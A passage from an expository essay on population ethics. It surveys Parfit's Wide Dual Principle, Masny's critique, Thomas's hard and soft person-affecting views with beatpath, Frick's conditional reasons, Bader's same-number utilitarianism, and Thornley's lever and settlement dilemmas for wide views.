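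At first, 52% of respondents preferred repellent, 37% preferred contraception and 11% had no preference. After the researchers explained the non-identity problem, the share with no preference rose to 19%, mostly because people stopped preferring contraception. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 was the strongest preference for repellent, the average rose only from 4.26 to 4.40.

When respondents explained their answers in their own words, 135 of the 763 mentioned non-identity. Doolabh and colleagues judged that it had no influence on the answers of 116 of them, partly influenced 5 and determined the answers of 14. This suggests that few people discount benefits because they change who exists. But most respondents never mentioned the issue, and many objected to contraception for other reasons, especially that it would limit women's reproductive freedom.

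In *No harm done?*, Kopec and Bruner studied how people behave in a modified dictator game. In the ordinary game, one participant, the dictator, receives a dollar and decides how much to give to another. In the modified game, each dictator had eleven possible recipients, one for each amount from nothing to a dollar in ten-cent steps. The amount the dictator gave determined who received it, so the recipient could not have received more.

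Dictators gave an average of 23.8 cents in the ordinary game and 15.5 cents in the modified one. The proportion who gave nothing rose from 32% to 45%. In the ordinary game, 45% of participants said that giving nothing harms the recipient, compared with 19% in the modified game.

People therefore seem less generous when no particular person could complain of receiving too little. But the experiment created no one, and the participant who would have received fifty cents existed and went without it. The dictators also had to think about eleven strangers instead of one, which may have weakened their concern for the recipient. Even if most people hold a two-tier view, Case Two remains a problem for it, because a widely held view can still rank outcomes in a circle.

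### Benefits to all and benefits to each

Parfit came to think he had made two mistakes in 1984. He had rejected a strong argument merely because its conclusion was implausible, and he had rejected the principle about total benefits when he should have combined it with another.

Case Seven shows why Parfit wanted a combination. Tom and Dick could both live to 40, or Tom could live to 80 and Dick never exist. The total is 80 years either way, but most people think it better if Tom lives to 80. A two-tier view could explain this by giving less weight to Dick's existential benefit. Parfit instead proposed that when the total benefit is the same, it is better if it is shared equally among fewer people. By this principle, one person at level 100 is better than ten other people at level 10 each.

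According to Parfit's Wide Dual Principle, an outcome is better in one way if it gives people a greater total benefit, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. He called these "benefits to all" and "benefits to each".

| Case | Benefits to all, in billions | Benefits to each | Wide Dual Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-size | 800 against 400 | 80 against 40 | The first is better |
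| Larger-population | 800 against 4,000 | 80 against 40 | Depends on the weights |
| Addition | 800 against 1,600 | 80 against 80 | The second is better |

In the equal-size case, the replacement is worse in both ways. The addition is better in one way and worse in neither, so the principle is inconsistent with Narveson's neutrality about making happy people. In the larger-population case, the replacement gives people five times as much in total but half as much each.

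Parfit said only that a much greater benefit of one kind, total or per person, outweighs a slightly greater benefit of the other. His Case Ten compares one million people at level 1,000 with one hundred billion people at level 1. The larger population receives about a hundred times the total benefit, but each of its members receives about a thousandth as much. Parfit judged the larger population worse. The total view ranks it higher, so his principle is not equivalent to the total view.

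Parfit gave no formula, but the following two illustrate how much depends on the weights. Each applies to outcomes where everyone has the same positive welfare level, and multiplies the number of people by that level raised to some power.

| Illustrative formula | Case Ten | Larger-population case | People at level 1 needed to outweigh 10 billion at level 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number × level squared | The smaller population is better | The larger population is better | More than 64 trillion |
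| Number × level to the fourth power | The smaller population is better | The smaller population is better | More than about 410 quadrillion |

With the squared formula, the million people in Case Ten have a value of 1 trillion, and the hundred billion have a value of 100 billion. But in the larger-population case, the 10 billion people at level 80 have a value of 64 trillion, and the 100 billion at level 40 have a value of 160 trillion. Anyone who accepts Parfit's verdict about Case Ten can therefore still favour replacing the better-off population with the larger, worse-off one. We need a power above about 3.3 to condemn that replacement with a formula of this kind.

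The squared formula matches a proposal in Masny's *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle* (2020). Masny suggests comparing ratios when the two kinds of benefit conflict. If one outcome gives each person three times as much and the other gives twice as much in total, the first is better. Comparing ratios this way is equivalent to multiplying the total benefit by the benefit to each person, which gives the number of people times the square of their level. Masny doesn't think this product has any moral significance of its own.

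### The Repugnant Conclusion returns

Raising the power increases the number of people needed for the Repugnant Conclusion, but doesn't avoid it. Masny shows that the problem arises whenever a large enough advantage in total benefit can always outweigh an advantage in the benefit to each person, because we can then keep adding people at level 1 until their population is better.

Parfit clearly rejected the response that benefits to each always come first, since he thought much greater benefits to all could outweigh slightly greater benefits to each. That response implies that one person at level 80 is better than a million people at level 79, and that one person at level −80 is worse than a million at level −79.

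Another response is to set a limit. Perhaps no total can compensate for lives that are more than ten times less good. Masny tests this idea with three populations:

- A has 1,000 people at level 100.
- B has 1 million people at level 10.
- C has 1 billion people at level 1.

From A to B, each person's benefit falls to a tenth while the total rises a hundredfold, so B can be better than A. The same is true from B to C. But from A to C, each person's benefit falls to a hundredth, a larger drop than the limit allows, so A is better than C. The ranking is circular, and Parfit had rejected the narrow principle partly because it led to a circle.

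Near the end of his paper, Parfit acknowledged that his principle might be a premise in other arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. He thought we might justifiably add the belief that no increase in total benefits can make up for great losses in the quality of people's lives. Masny's example shows that this belief cannot simply take the form of a limit, unless we give up either the possibility of trade-offs or Parfit's claim that "better than" is transitive.

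### Unequal populations and averages

In the cases so far, everyone in each outcome has the same level of welfare, so the benefit to each person equals the average. Any version of the Wide Dual Principle then gives the same verdicts as an impersonal view that combines total and average welfare with the same weights. Which people receive the benefits also makes no difference. Parfit's version still explains these verdicts differently, as the Wide Total Principle did. But it gives no extra weight to a particular person ending up worse off, and that extra weight is what attracted many people to narrow principles.

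Most real populations are unequal, but Parfit put off discussing them. Masny considers what "benefits each person more" could mean for such populations. The simplest answer is that the average is higher, but this faces familiar objections to average views. Suppose there are 10 people at welfare level 100, and we could add 10 more at level 10 without affecting anyone else. Total welfare would rise from 1,000 to 1,100, but the average would fall from 100 to 55. If we rank outcomes by multiplying the total by the average, the addition makes the outcome worse, even though the extra people have lives worth living.

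On this reading, it would even be better to add one person at level −100 than to add those 10 people at level 10. Adding the one person leaves a total of 900 and an average of about 82, with a product of about 73,600. Adding the 10 people gives a product of 60,500. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion.

To condemn the larger-population replacement, we must give more weight to the average, but this makes the first of these problems worse. Under the squared formula, which corresponds to multiplying the total by the average, adding one person to a large population with an average of 80 makes things worse unless that person is above level 40. Under the formula that uses the fourth power, the person must be above level 60.

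Averages also cause problems when everyone's life is bad. Adding someone at level −10 to ten people at level −100 improves the average enough to improve the product too, although the only change is one more miserable life. And if we average over everyone who ever lives, the value of having a child now depends on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, an implication Parfit had objected to in 1984.

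The combined principle avoids some objections to the average view alone. Adding people at level 79 to an equal number at level 80 barely lowers the average and almost doubles the total, so it makes the outcome better. In Parfit's example of the two hells, the far greater total of suffering in the larger hell should easily outweigh its slightly better average.

Masny prefers a reading that does not use averages. On this reading, one population benefits each person more if some of its members are better off than everyone in the other and none is worse off than anyone in the other. When the populations are the same size, it also benefits each person more if we can pair its members with the other's so that some are better off than their partners and none is worse off. If neither population benefits each person more and they are not equal, we compare only total benefits. This reading avoids the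 Sadistic Conclusion and implies that adding people with good lives never makes things worse.

But on this reading, adding a single person can reverse the verdict. Suppose one population has one million people at level 1,000 and one person at level 1, and the alternative has one hundred billion people at level 2. The person at level 1 is worse off than everyone in the larger population, so we cannot say that the smaller one benefits each person more. Only the totals then count, and the larger population is better because its total is greater. Since almost any two large populations will have some overlap in their members' levels, this reading would nearly always agree with the total view about populations of different sizes.

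## Comparing only equal numbers of people: Thomas, Frick and Bader, 2019–2023

On Parfit's final principle, adding happy people makes an outcome better in at least one way. Many philosophers who would condemn replacing a better-off population reject that idea. They are drawn to the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would be bad, but no moral reason to create a person just because their life would be good. Narveson first discussed the asymmetry in 1967, and McMahan named it in 1981.

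Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, supports the asymmetry with an observation from Broome. When safer roads save lives, the people saved have descendants, whose total welfare is far greater than that of the people saved. Yet nobody counts these descendants when deciding how much a safer road is worth. Broome had argued against the asymmetry for almost fifteen years but admitted that he still found it intuitively appealing.

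The asymmetry makes it harder to say what is wrong with the replacement in the equal-size case. If we have no reason to create 10 billion people at level 80, and none to create 10 billion at level 40, it is unclear why we should have more reason to create the better-off group. If the explanation were that lives at level 40 are themselves objectionable, then, as Frick points out, it would presumably also be wrong to create such people when the only alternative was to create nobody. Defenders of the asymmetry therefore need a reason that applies only when one group of people would exist instead of another. The abstract of the University of Oxford's *2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture* (2025) still describes it as notoriously difficult to formulate a plausible theory that includes and explains the asymmetry.

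### Thomas's wide, hard view

Thomas developed several theories of this kind in 2019, after rejecting harm minimization. They differ on two questions, one of which is whether we ought to create a person at level 10 instead of a different person at level 1. Thomas calls a theory wide if it requires this and narrow if it permits either choice. These definitions only roughly match the older use of the words.

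The other question is whether good new lives can make up for a loss to people who exist anyway. Suppose Adam could live alone at level 10, or Adam, Eve and Cain could all live at level 9. A hard theory forbids creating Eve and Cain, because Adam would lose 1 unit. A soft theory permits either option. In a talk on the paper, Thomas suggested that wide, hard views are probably the most popular.

His wide, hard view compares two options in three steps:

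1. Compare the total welfare of the necessary people, who exist in both outcomes.
2. Find which outcome has fewer contingent people, who exist in only one of the two. Multiply that smaller number by the average welfare of the contingent people in each outcome, and compare the results.
3. The larger group of contingent people has some excess members. Credit each of them with the average welfare of that group, and count their total only if it is negative.

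The strength of the reason to choose one option over the other is the sum of these three amounts. In the second step, we scale down the total welfare of the larger group of contingent people by the ratio of the two groups' sizes. If one group is ten times as large as the other, we count a tenth of its total welfare.

| Case | Necessary people, in billions | Contingent people up to the smaller number, in billions | Excess people | Permissible |
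|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-size | None | 800 against 400 | None | Only the first |
| Larger-population | None | 800 against 400 | 90 billion at level 40, not counted | Only the first |
| Addition | 800 against 800 | None | 10 billion at level 80, not counted | Both |

In the larger-population case, the 100 billion people have a total of 4,000 billion, but we count only a tenth of it, so the replacement falls short by 400 billion. If the extra people in the addition case were at level −40, their total would be −400 billion, and creating them would be wrong.

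No particular people in the larger group count as the excess. Thomas arrived at this rule by changing Meacham's use of counterparts. Meacham chose whichever matching produced the least harm. Thomas matches everyone who exists in both outcomes with themselves, then matches as many of the others as possible, treating every way of doing so as equally likely to be correct. Each remaining person in the smaller group is then equally likely to be matched with any remaining person in the larger group, so the larger group counts at its average welfare.

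This avoids an arbitrary choice about who suffers the harm, but it brings back some of the problems with averages. When two populations have no members in common and both have positive average welfare, the wide, hard view favours the one with the higher average. Suppose we could create either 10 people at level 50 or 20 different people, half at level 60 and half at level 30. The larger group's average is 45, so the view requires us to create the smaller group. Yet the larger group contains 10 people who are better off than anyone in the smaller one, and 10 others with good lives. Meacham's view permits creating either group.

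The wide, hard view also shares the most awkward consequence of Meacham's view. If we could create either 1,000 people at level 81 or 10 billion others at level 80, then on this view we would compare 81,000 units with 80,000 and have to create the 1,000 people.

It does improve on the average view in two ways. It permits adding people at level 79 to people who will be at level 80 anyway, because the extra people do not lower anyone's score. It also counts excess people whose lives are bad, so it implies that Parfit's hell with ten million victims is worse than his hell with ten.

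### What good lives can justify

Suppose we could create either nobody or three people, with Eve and Cain at level 10 and Abel at level −1. Harm minimization forbids creating them because doing so would harm Abel. The same reasoning favours extinction for humanity as a whole, since some future people are bound to have bad lives. Thomas thinks we may create a group whose members would have good lives on average. The wide, hard view permits this because it counts excess people at their average level.

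He explains the permission with Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. The good lives of Eve and Cain can justify creating all three people, even though nothing requires us to create them. Pummer has since proposed a similar view, on which suffering in a new life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, but happiness gives us only a permitting reason to create it.

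But if the good lives of Eve and Cain can justify creating Abel, it is puzzling that they could not also justify a small loss to Adam. Thomas left the choice between hard and soft theories open in 2019 partly for this reason. In the version published in 2022, Thomas gave new arguments that creating good lives can justify doing harm but never require it.

A drawback of soft theories, however, is that they can permit the replacement if the new population is large enough. On Thomas's wide, soft view, the welfare of excess people with good lives can cancel a reason against creating the larger population, but cannot turn it into a reason in favour. In the larger-population case, the replacement falls short by 400 billion units, but the 90 billion excess people have 3,600 billion between them, which more than cancels the shortfall and makes the replacement permissible. With only 15 billion people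 at level 40, the excess people would have 200 billion units, which is too little, and the replacement would be wrong. It becomes permissible at 20 billion people, when the two populations have the same total welfare.

The wide, soft view always permits an option with the greatest total welfare. It therefore permits, but does not require, replacing 10 billion people at level 80 with 800 billion at level 1. Its advantage is that it also permits us to create 10 billion people at level 80 instead of 1,000 at level 81. The wide, hard view prohibits the larger-population replacement but sometimes requires us to choose a tiny population.

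### A cycle among three options

The three steps compare only two options at a time, and combining the results can lead in a circle. Thomas's example is the one in which harm minimization did the same:

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Does not exist | Does not exist |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

On the wide, hard view, we once again ought to choose option 2 over option 1, because Adam gains 5, and option 3 over option 2, because the three people together gain 30. But we also ought to choose option 1 over option 3, because Adam would lose 5 in option 3 and the good lives that Eve and Cain would have there do not count.

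Elections can produce the same pattern. One majority may prefer candidate A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Thomas adapted beatpath, a method Markus Schulze devised for elections, by replacing the size of each majority with the strength of the reason to choose one option over another.

To apply the method, we look for chains of options in which we ought to choose each option over the one before it. A chain is as strong as its weakest step. Option A defeats option B if the strongest chain from B to A is stronger than any chain from A to B. We may choose any option that no other option defeats.

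Option 3 defeats option 2 because the direct step from 2 to 3 has a strength of 30, while the only way back, through option 1, consists of two steps with a strength of 5 each. Neither of the other pairs produces a winner. The step from 3 to 1 has a strength of 5, and the way back through option 2 is equally strong because its weakest step is also 5. Likewise, the step from 1 to 2 and the way back through option 3 both have a strength of 5. Only options 1 and 3 are therefore permissible.

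This method always permits at least one option when the number of options is finite. If we ought to choose one option over each of the others in two-way choices, the method requires that option. It therefore gives the right answer in Ross's case, where harm minimization failed.

Thomas compared beatpath with several alternatives, including Gerard Vong's proposal to add up the reasons for and against each option. Suppose three options form a cycle in which every reason is equally strong. Vong's rule permits all three. But if we add a fourth option that differs from one of them only in that the agent also twitches her nose, Vong's rule requires the option that beats both near-identical ones. Beatpath still permits all four, which seems right, because who will exist should not depend on whether the agent could also twitch her nose.

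Beatpath oddly requires us to choose option 1 when only options 1 and 3 are available, but permits option 3 once option 2 is added, even though option 2 is itself forbidden. Critics of Meacham's view objected to the same kind of dependence on other options. Thomas thinks the asymmetry strongly suggests cycles like this one, but he does not regard them as a strong objection to the asymmetry. He also notes that a theory can keep the asymmetry and avoid cycles if it never requires us to create extra people, however much that would benefit those who exist anyway. The soft theories avoid this particular cycle because they allow the lives of Eve and Cain to justify Adam's loss, so options 1 and 3 are both permissible in a two-way choice.

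### Frick's conditional reasons

Thomas's procedure leaves excess happy people out of the count, but it does not explain why we have no reason to create them. Frick tries to explain this by rejecting the idea that well-being is something to promote. If a value is something to promote, we have the same kind of reason to create new people who will have it as to increase it among existing people. Many values do not work like this. Justice, for example, gives us a reason to treat one another fairly, but no reason to create more people so that they can treat one another fairly.

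Promises are Frick's main example. We have a reason not to make a promise we won't be able to keep, but no reason to make one just because we could keep it. The reason to keep a promise depends on our having made it to somebody. Frick thinks our reasons to benefit a person likewise depend on that person's existence.

Frick argues that people's well-being matters because people matter, and that people matter because of properties that give them moral status, such as the ability to choose their own ends. Someone who never exists has no such properties, so their lack of a happy life is of no moral concern. If we had a reason to create happy people, failing to create them would be a moral concern, so Frick concludes that we have no such reason.

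Frick still has to explain how there can be a reason not to create a miserable person, who also does not exist yet. He says we have a reason to avoid the combination of creating a person and failing to give them a life worth living. If nothing could make the person's life worth living, the only way to avoid the combination is not to create them. If their life would be good, we avoid the combination whether or not we create them. If we had a reason to give someone a life worth living only once we had created them, that reason would come too late to count against creating them.

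For replacement, Frick adds the Selection Requirement. If we are going to create one of two people, both of whom would have lives worth living, we have a reason to create the one who would be better off. This gives the expected verdict about Clare without implying that she has any reason to have a child. Promises again provide a parallel. If I am going to make either a promise to Ann that I would keep only partly or a similar promise to Bob that I would keep fully, I have a reason to make the promise to Bob.

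Frick connects this requirement with his main idea by arguing that, once a person exists, we have a reason to want their life to go as well as possible, and not merely as well as it could have gone for them. By having the happier child, a woman brings the world closer to what she has reason to want. But every actual life falls short of the best imaginable one, so by this reasoning the world that comes closest to what we have reason to want might be one with no new people in it. Frick avoids this conclusion by applying the requirement only if we are going to create someone, but then much of his explanation depends on that condition.

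The Selection Requirement compares one new person with another. We can apply it to the equal-size case by pairing the members of the two populations. In the addition case, Frick's principles give no reason for or against the extra people. The larger-population case needs a further step. Everyone in the smaller population is better off than everyone in the larger one, so it would be natural to say that we have a reason to choose the smaller. But when some members of each population are better off than some members of the other, we need a rule for combining their lives, such as Thomas's second step, because the Selection Requirement doesn't provide one.

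Frick published the argument in 2020 as *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, and several critics have replied. Aaron (2022) argues that promises and the other proposed parallels do not resemble procreation, and denies that the asymmetry follows from the idea that we should benefit people for their own sake. *Against conditional beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons to bring about valuable states of affairs with reasons that come from concern for people.

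Parfit's wide principle supports this complaint. Someone who accepts it can care about well-being only because it is good for the people who have it, and still believe that creating happy people is good because it benefits them. Frick knew of this position and thought it misunderstood our reasons for benefiting people. But his claim that people's well-being matters because people matter doesn't establish the asymmetry by itself. He also needs the claim that a reason to create happy people would make their absence a matter of concern, which a defender of existential benefits could deny.

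In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) examine Frick's principle about combinations and the rules for drawing conclusions from it. They consider his account more plausible than earlier ones. Frick conceded that relying on this principle would beg the question unless he first argued that there is no reason to create happy people, so his account depends heavily on that argument, which Aaron disputes. Aaron's *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (2023) offers a rival theory that is also meant to explain both judgements together.

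### Bader's same-number utilitarianism

In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, Bader starts from the old complaint that the total view treats people as containers for happiness. He wants a theory in which one outcome can be better than another only because of how well things go for the people in them, and asks how much of the total view such a theory can keep.

If we can add up gains and losses across people, we can rank outcomes that contain the same people. Bader thinks we can do this by considering the people together instead of one at a time, without adopting the point of view of the universe. If we are also impartial about who the people are, we can rank outcomes that contain different people in equal numbers. But to rank populations of different sizes, we would need to say that existing is better or worse for a person than never existing. Like Broome, Bader rejects such comparisons,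 because someone who never exists has no life to compare.

The result is same-number utilitarianism. If two populations are the same size, the one with more total welfare is better. If they differ in size, neither is better, nor are they equally good. In the equal-size case, the replacement is worse because it has 400 billion units of welfare rather than 800 billion. In the larger-population and addition cases, the outcomes are not comparable. On Bader's view, we may choose any option that is not worse than another if it also satisfies a further rule about bad lives, so the larger-population replacement is permissible.

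Bader's view gives Parfit's Principle Q a person-affecting explanation. But whereas Q simply doesn't cover populations of unequal size, Bader's view holds that they cannot be compared. If the worse-off population in the equal-size case had one extra member, it would no longer be worse. Policies hardly ever lead to exactly the same number of people centuries later, so the view would almost never provide a welfare-based objection to a real replacement if everyone's life was worth living.

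*Repugnance and replacement*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar objection to a procedure that begins by comparing populations of equal size. It suggests that we could instead rule out an option whenever another is better according to each of several theories. For instance, we could rule out a population if another had both a higher total and a higher average. This would rule out replacing 10 billion people at level 80 with 10 billion and one people at level 40. It would permit either option in the larger-population case, where the total and the average conflict. But if the extra people in the addition case were at level 81, adding them would raise both the total and the average, so we would have to create them, contrary to the asymmetry.

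Bader also needs to explain why we should not create miserable people, since on his view their existence does not make an outcome worse. In *The asymmetry*, a chapter of *Ethics and Existence*, he imagines a life that keeps getting worse. It would have been better at half the length, better still at a quarter, and so on without end. An ideal agent who always shortened a life when that made it better would cut this life so short that it never began. Creating it is therefore inconsistent with always acting on our reasons to shorten it. A happy life gives us no such reasons, so we may create it or not.

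Some bad lives begin well, and an agent who ended such a life at its best point would still have created it. Bader therefore gives the agent only two choices at each moment, to end the life or let it run its full course. Ending the life early is always better than letting it run its full course, so the argument still rules out creating the life.

This is an ingenious way to avoid comparing existence with non-existence. It assumes that a life has no minimum length and that no good in it stays equally large however short the life becomes. It is surprising that the case against creating a miserable person depends on these assumptions, when the person's suffering seems reason enough.

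### Choices under uncertainty

All these verdicts are for cases where we know what each option will lead to. Thomas shows that harm minimization gives badly wrong results when it is extended to uncertain choices in the obvious way, by minimizing expected harm (the sum of the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability).

Suppose Eve will exist only if we choose to create her, and her welfare level will depend on the toss of a coin. She will be at level 100 if it lands on heads or tails, and at level −1 if it lands on its edge, which is extremely unlikely. Creating her does 1 unit of harm if the coin lands on its edge and no harm otherwise, so the expected harm is tiny but greater than zero. Not creating her does no harm. We must therefore not create Eve, and since anybody might turn out to have a bad life, we should never create anyone unless it prevents some greater harm.

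Comparing Eve's expected welfare under each option might avoid this, but if her non-existence counts as zero, failing to create her when she would certainly have been at level 10 harms her by 10 units, which makes creating her a duty. Making an exception for people who are certain not to exist does not help much. Suppose one option puts both Adam and Eve at level 10, and the other puts Adam at 15 and creates Eve, also at 15, only if the coin lands on its edge. The second option would then harm Eve by almost 10 units, outweighing Adam's gain of 5.

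Another test, which compares how well off Eve would be on average if she existed, can favour guaranteeing her a miserable life. For example, if the choice is between certainly creating her at level −10 and creating her at level −11 only if the coin lands on its edge, the test favours the first option because −10 is higher than −11.

Thomas's own solution is to find general principles that turn risky choices into choices without risk. Each principle gives conditions under which we must treat two choices alike:

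- **Personwise Supervenience:** each person has the same probability, in both choices, of getting any particular level under one option and any particular level under the other.
- **Statewise Supervenience:** in each possible state of the world, the same number of people, in both choices, would get any particular level under one option and any particular level under the other.
- **Scale Invariance:** one choice is simply a larger version of the other, with the same number of exact copies of each person.

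In the first two conditions, non-existence can take the place of a level.

To see how they work together, suppose that Ann would be at level 10 if a ball drawn from an urn was red or blue and at level −1 if it was green, with each colour equally likely. Scale Invariance implies that we should treat the choice whether to create Ann like the choice whether to create Ann, Bea and Cat, who would all share her fate. Personwise Supervenience lets us change which colour is bad for whom, so that red is bad for Ann, blue for Bea and green for Cat. Now exactly one of them is at level −1 whichever ball we draw. Statewise Supervenience implies that it doesn't matter which of them it is, so we can suppose that it is always Cat.

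That removes the uncertainty. Creating one person with a one-third chance of a slightly bad life is permissible if and only if it is permissible to create two people at level 10 and one at level −1. Similarly, creating one person with a one-in-a-million risk of a bad life corresponds to creating a million people, one of whom will certainly have a bad life. We can hardly forbid people to have children because of such a small risk, so we should also accept that good lives can justify creating some bad ones.

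Thomas proved that, given these three principles, a theory's verdicts about choices without uncertainty determine its verdicts about risky choices. His proof covers choices with finitely many possible outcomes whose probabilities are fractions. The principles do not favour the asymmetry. If we maximize total welfare when we know the outcomes, they imply that we should maximize expected total welfare when we don't. Minimizing expected harm also satisfies them, so they don't correct a theory whose verdicts about choices without uncertainty are wrong.

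To extend the wide, hard view to uncertain outcomes, we replace the numbers and totals in its three steps with their expected values. We calculate the contingent people's average by dividing their expected total welfare by their expected number, which can differ from the expected value of their average. Suppose one policy would certainly lead to 10 billion people at level 80. Another has a one-in-ten chance of leading to 100 billion different people at level 40 and otherwise leads to no people. Each has an expected population of 10 billion, so we compare their expected total welfare, 800 billion and 400 billion, and must choose the first policy.

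A smaller example raises a difficulty for wide theories. One option creates Eve at level 1 if a coin lands on heads and nobody if it lands on tails. The other creates nobody on heads and Eve at level 10 on tails. Both options create the same expected number of people, so the wide theories require the second. But if we knew that the coin would land on heads, we would be choosing between Eve at level 1 and nobody, and either would be permissible. The same is true if we knew that it would land on tails, except that Eve would be at level 10. It is hard to see why we should have a duty when we don't know the result if we would have none whichever result we knew. Thomas finds the case unclear, and suggests that creating Eve at level 10 might be better without being required.

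Thomas also applied his theories to the long-term future. Suppose that humanity will probably have a great future, but that there are equally small chances of extinction and of a drab future, which would have as many people as the great one but with lives barely worth living on average. At some cost to people alive now, we could either remove the risk of extinction or ensure that a great future, with different people in it, replaces the drab one. Thomas assumes that the two projects have the same expected total welfare and that, on the total view, either is better than doing nothing. On the wide, hard view, we may not remove the extinction risk if the only alternative is to do nothing, because the cost falls on necessary people and the benefit consists of excess good lives. But we must improve the drab future, because this replaces worse-off people with an equal number of better-off ones.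 On the wide, soft view, we may choose either project, but we may not do nothing.

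## Choices made in steps and people who divide: Thornley's objections, from 2024

Thomas, Frick and Bader all hold that we need not create happy people, but that if one of two equally large groups will exist, we should choose the better-off one. Elliott Thornley argues that nobody can combine these claims without letting right and wrong depend on things that don't matter. He made the argument in a working paper, *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (March 2024), and in a shorter version posted under the initials EJT, *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (April 2024). PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, lists a revised version of the paper as forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*.

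The argument applies to any view that permits but does not require us to create people with good lives, other things being equal. Suppose we must create either Amy at level 1 or Bobby at level 100. Thornley follows Thomas in calling a view narrow if it permits either choice and wide if it requires us to create Bobby.

He argues against narrow views by adding a third option, creating both Amy and Bobby at level 10. A narrow view then has to do one of three things. It can permit creating Amy alone, although the third option is better for her and gives Bobby a good life too. It can permit creating both, although Bobby could have been at level 100. Or it can imply that adding an option we ought not to choose can make it wrong to create Amy alone.

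### Amy first, Bobby later

Wide views avoid that problem, since they never permitted creating Amy alone. But suppose we first make a final decision about whether to create Amy at level 1, and later decide whether to create Bobby at level 100. Nobody else is affected. Taken separately, each decision is between one happy person and nobody, so a wide view permits either answer. Yet if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, we get the result that a wide view forbids when we choose directly between them.

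Thornley makes the problem vivid with two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy. Pulling the right one prevents Bobby from being created.

| Left lever | Right lever | Who exists |
|---|---|---|
| Not pulled | Not pulled | Bobby at 100 |
| Pulled | Not pulled | Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100 |
| Not pulled | Pulled | Nobody |
| Pulled | Pulled | Amy at 1 |

If someone ties the levers together, we can only pull both or neither. The choice is then between Amy and Bobby, and a wide view forbids pulling both. What should a wide view imply when the levers are separate?

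A wide view could always permit us to pull one lever and then the other. Thornley calls this a permissive wide view. On this view, the same two movements, with the same effects on Amy and Bobby, are wrong if a string joins the levers but permissible otherwise.

A restrictive wide view never permits us to pull both levers. Thornley objects that it makes our duties depend on the distant past. If a friend asked whether she may have a child, we would have to ask about all her earlier decisions about having children. If she already has a child with a worse life than the new one would have, she must have the new one. If she once declined to have a happier child, she must not have this one, even if its life would be wonderful.

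A wide view might be permissive in some cases and restrictive in others, but Thornley has a general argument that it cannot escape both kinds of dependence:

1. When the levers are tied together, pulling both is wrong.
2. If tying them makes no moral difference, pulling both is also wrong when they are separate.
3. So anyone who has pulled the left lever must not pull the right one.
4. If past choices make no moral difference, someone who has not pulled the left lever must not pull the right one either.
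5. Pulling the right lever is just declining to create Bobby, so we must create Bobby whatever we did about Amy.

The conclusion contradicts the claim that we need not create happy people. A wide view must therefore reject step 2 or step 4.

Step 3 is open to question too. A sequence of acts can be wrong even if no single act is. For instance, it is permissible to skip any one visit to a friend in hospital, but not all of them. Thornley allows for restrictive views of this kind, but they don't avoid the problem because the past still makes the difference. Pulling the right lever would complete a wrong sequence if the left lever was already down, but not if it was still up.

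Past choices often matter in ethics, but usually for a reason we can identify. A second dose of medicine may be fatal because of the first, and a promise gives somebody a claim against us. Nothing similar applies here, because creating Bobby does the same for him whether or not Amy exists, and does nothing for her. So Thornley seems right that defenders of a wide view need to explain why past choices matter in this case.

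### Two settlements, forty years apart

The problem is the same with large populations. Suppose that in 2050 a government can found a settlement where 10 billion people at level 40 will live over the following centuries. In 2090 its successor can found another, for 10 billion different people at level 80. Neither settlement would affect the other or anyone else. If only the first government goes ahead, the people at level 40 exist and the people at level 80 don't, which is the worse outcome in the equal-size case.

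On a permissive view, neither government has done anything wrong, even though it would have been wrong to choose the first settlement in a single vote in 2050 on which of the two to found. On a restrictive view, what the government of 2090 must do depends on what its predecessor did. It must found the second settlement if its predecessor founded the first, but otherwise it need not. If the opportunities had come in the opposite order and the government of 2050 had turned down the people at level 80, the government of 2090 would have to turn down the people at level 40, although they would have had good lives and harmed nobody.

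Different people usually make decisions this far apart, a complication that Thornley's levers don't have. If a restrictive rule covers only an agent's own past choices, two generations can together bring about the replacement without either acting wrongly. If the rule also covers their predecessors' choices, people inherit duties from decisions they had no part in.

Thornley's cases challenge the reason wide views give for condemning the replacement. If it is fine to have the worse-off people and not the better-off ones when we decide about them separately, it is unclear why it should be wrong when circumstances force us to decide about them together. The argument does not directly show that wide views are wrong about a hasty AI transition, because that choice differs from the one about the settlements. Both settlements could exist, but once a hasty transition has happened, nobody can go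 back and create the people who would have followed a careful one.

### Whether the string removes options

Olle Risberg suggested to Thornley that tying the levers matters because it removes two options, creating both people and creating neither. A wide view could then permit creating just Amy when those options are available and forbid it when they are not. Meacham had already defended a view on which permissibility depends on the available alternatives.

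Thornley replied with a case involving four buttons. The first creates only Amy, the second only Bobby, the third both, and the fourth nobody. All four options are available, so Risberg's suggestion permits us to press the first button. Thornley thought this was against the spirit of wide views, even if it satisfies his definition.

The same is true on the wide views that philosophers have worked out in detail. On Meacham's view, pressing the first button does 99 units of harm, because Amy's counterpart in the outcome with only Bobby is at level 100. Pressing any of the other buttons does no harm. On both of Thomas's wide views, there is a reason of strength 99 to press the second button instead of the first, and no chain of reasons leads back to the first. On Bader's view, the first outcome is worse than the second because the populations are the same size. So Risberg's suggestion would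 require a different wide view from any of these, and anyone defending it would still have to explain why being able to create both people or neither makes it acceptable to create only the worse-off one.

### Judging the whole plan

Michael St. Jules, who discussed the argument with Thornley in the comments on his post, proposed that we judge whole plans in advance. Any plan that ends with just Amy is wrong as long as we could still end with just Bobby. Once we have irreversibly pulled the left lever, we can no longer end with just Bobby, and we may pull the right lever too. The views of Meacham, Thomas and Bader give these verdicts if we apply them to everything the agent can still bring about:

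| Situation | Possible outcomes | May we end with just Amy? |
|---|---|---|
| Levers tied together | Amy, or Bobby | No |
| Four buttons | Amy, Bobby, both, or nobody | No |
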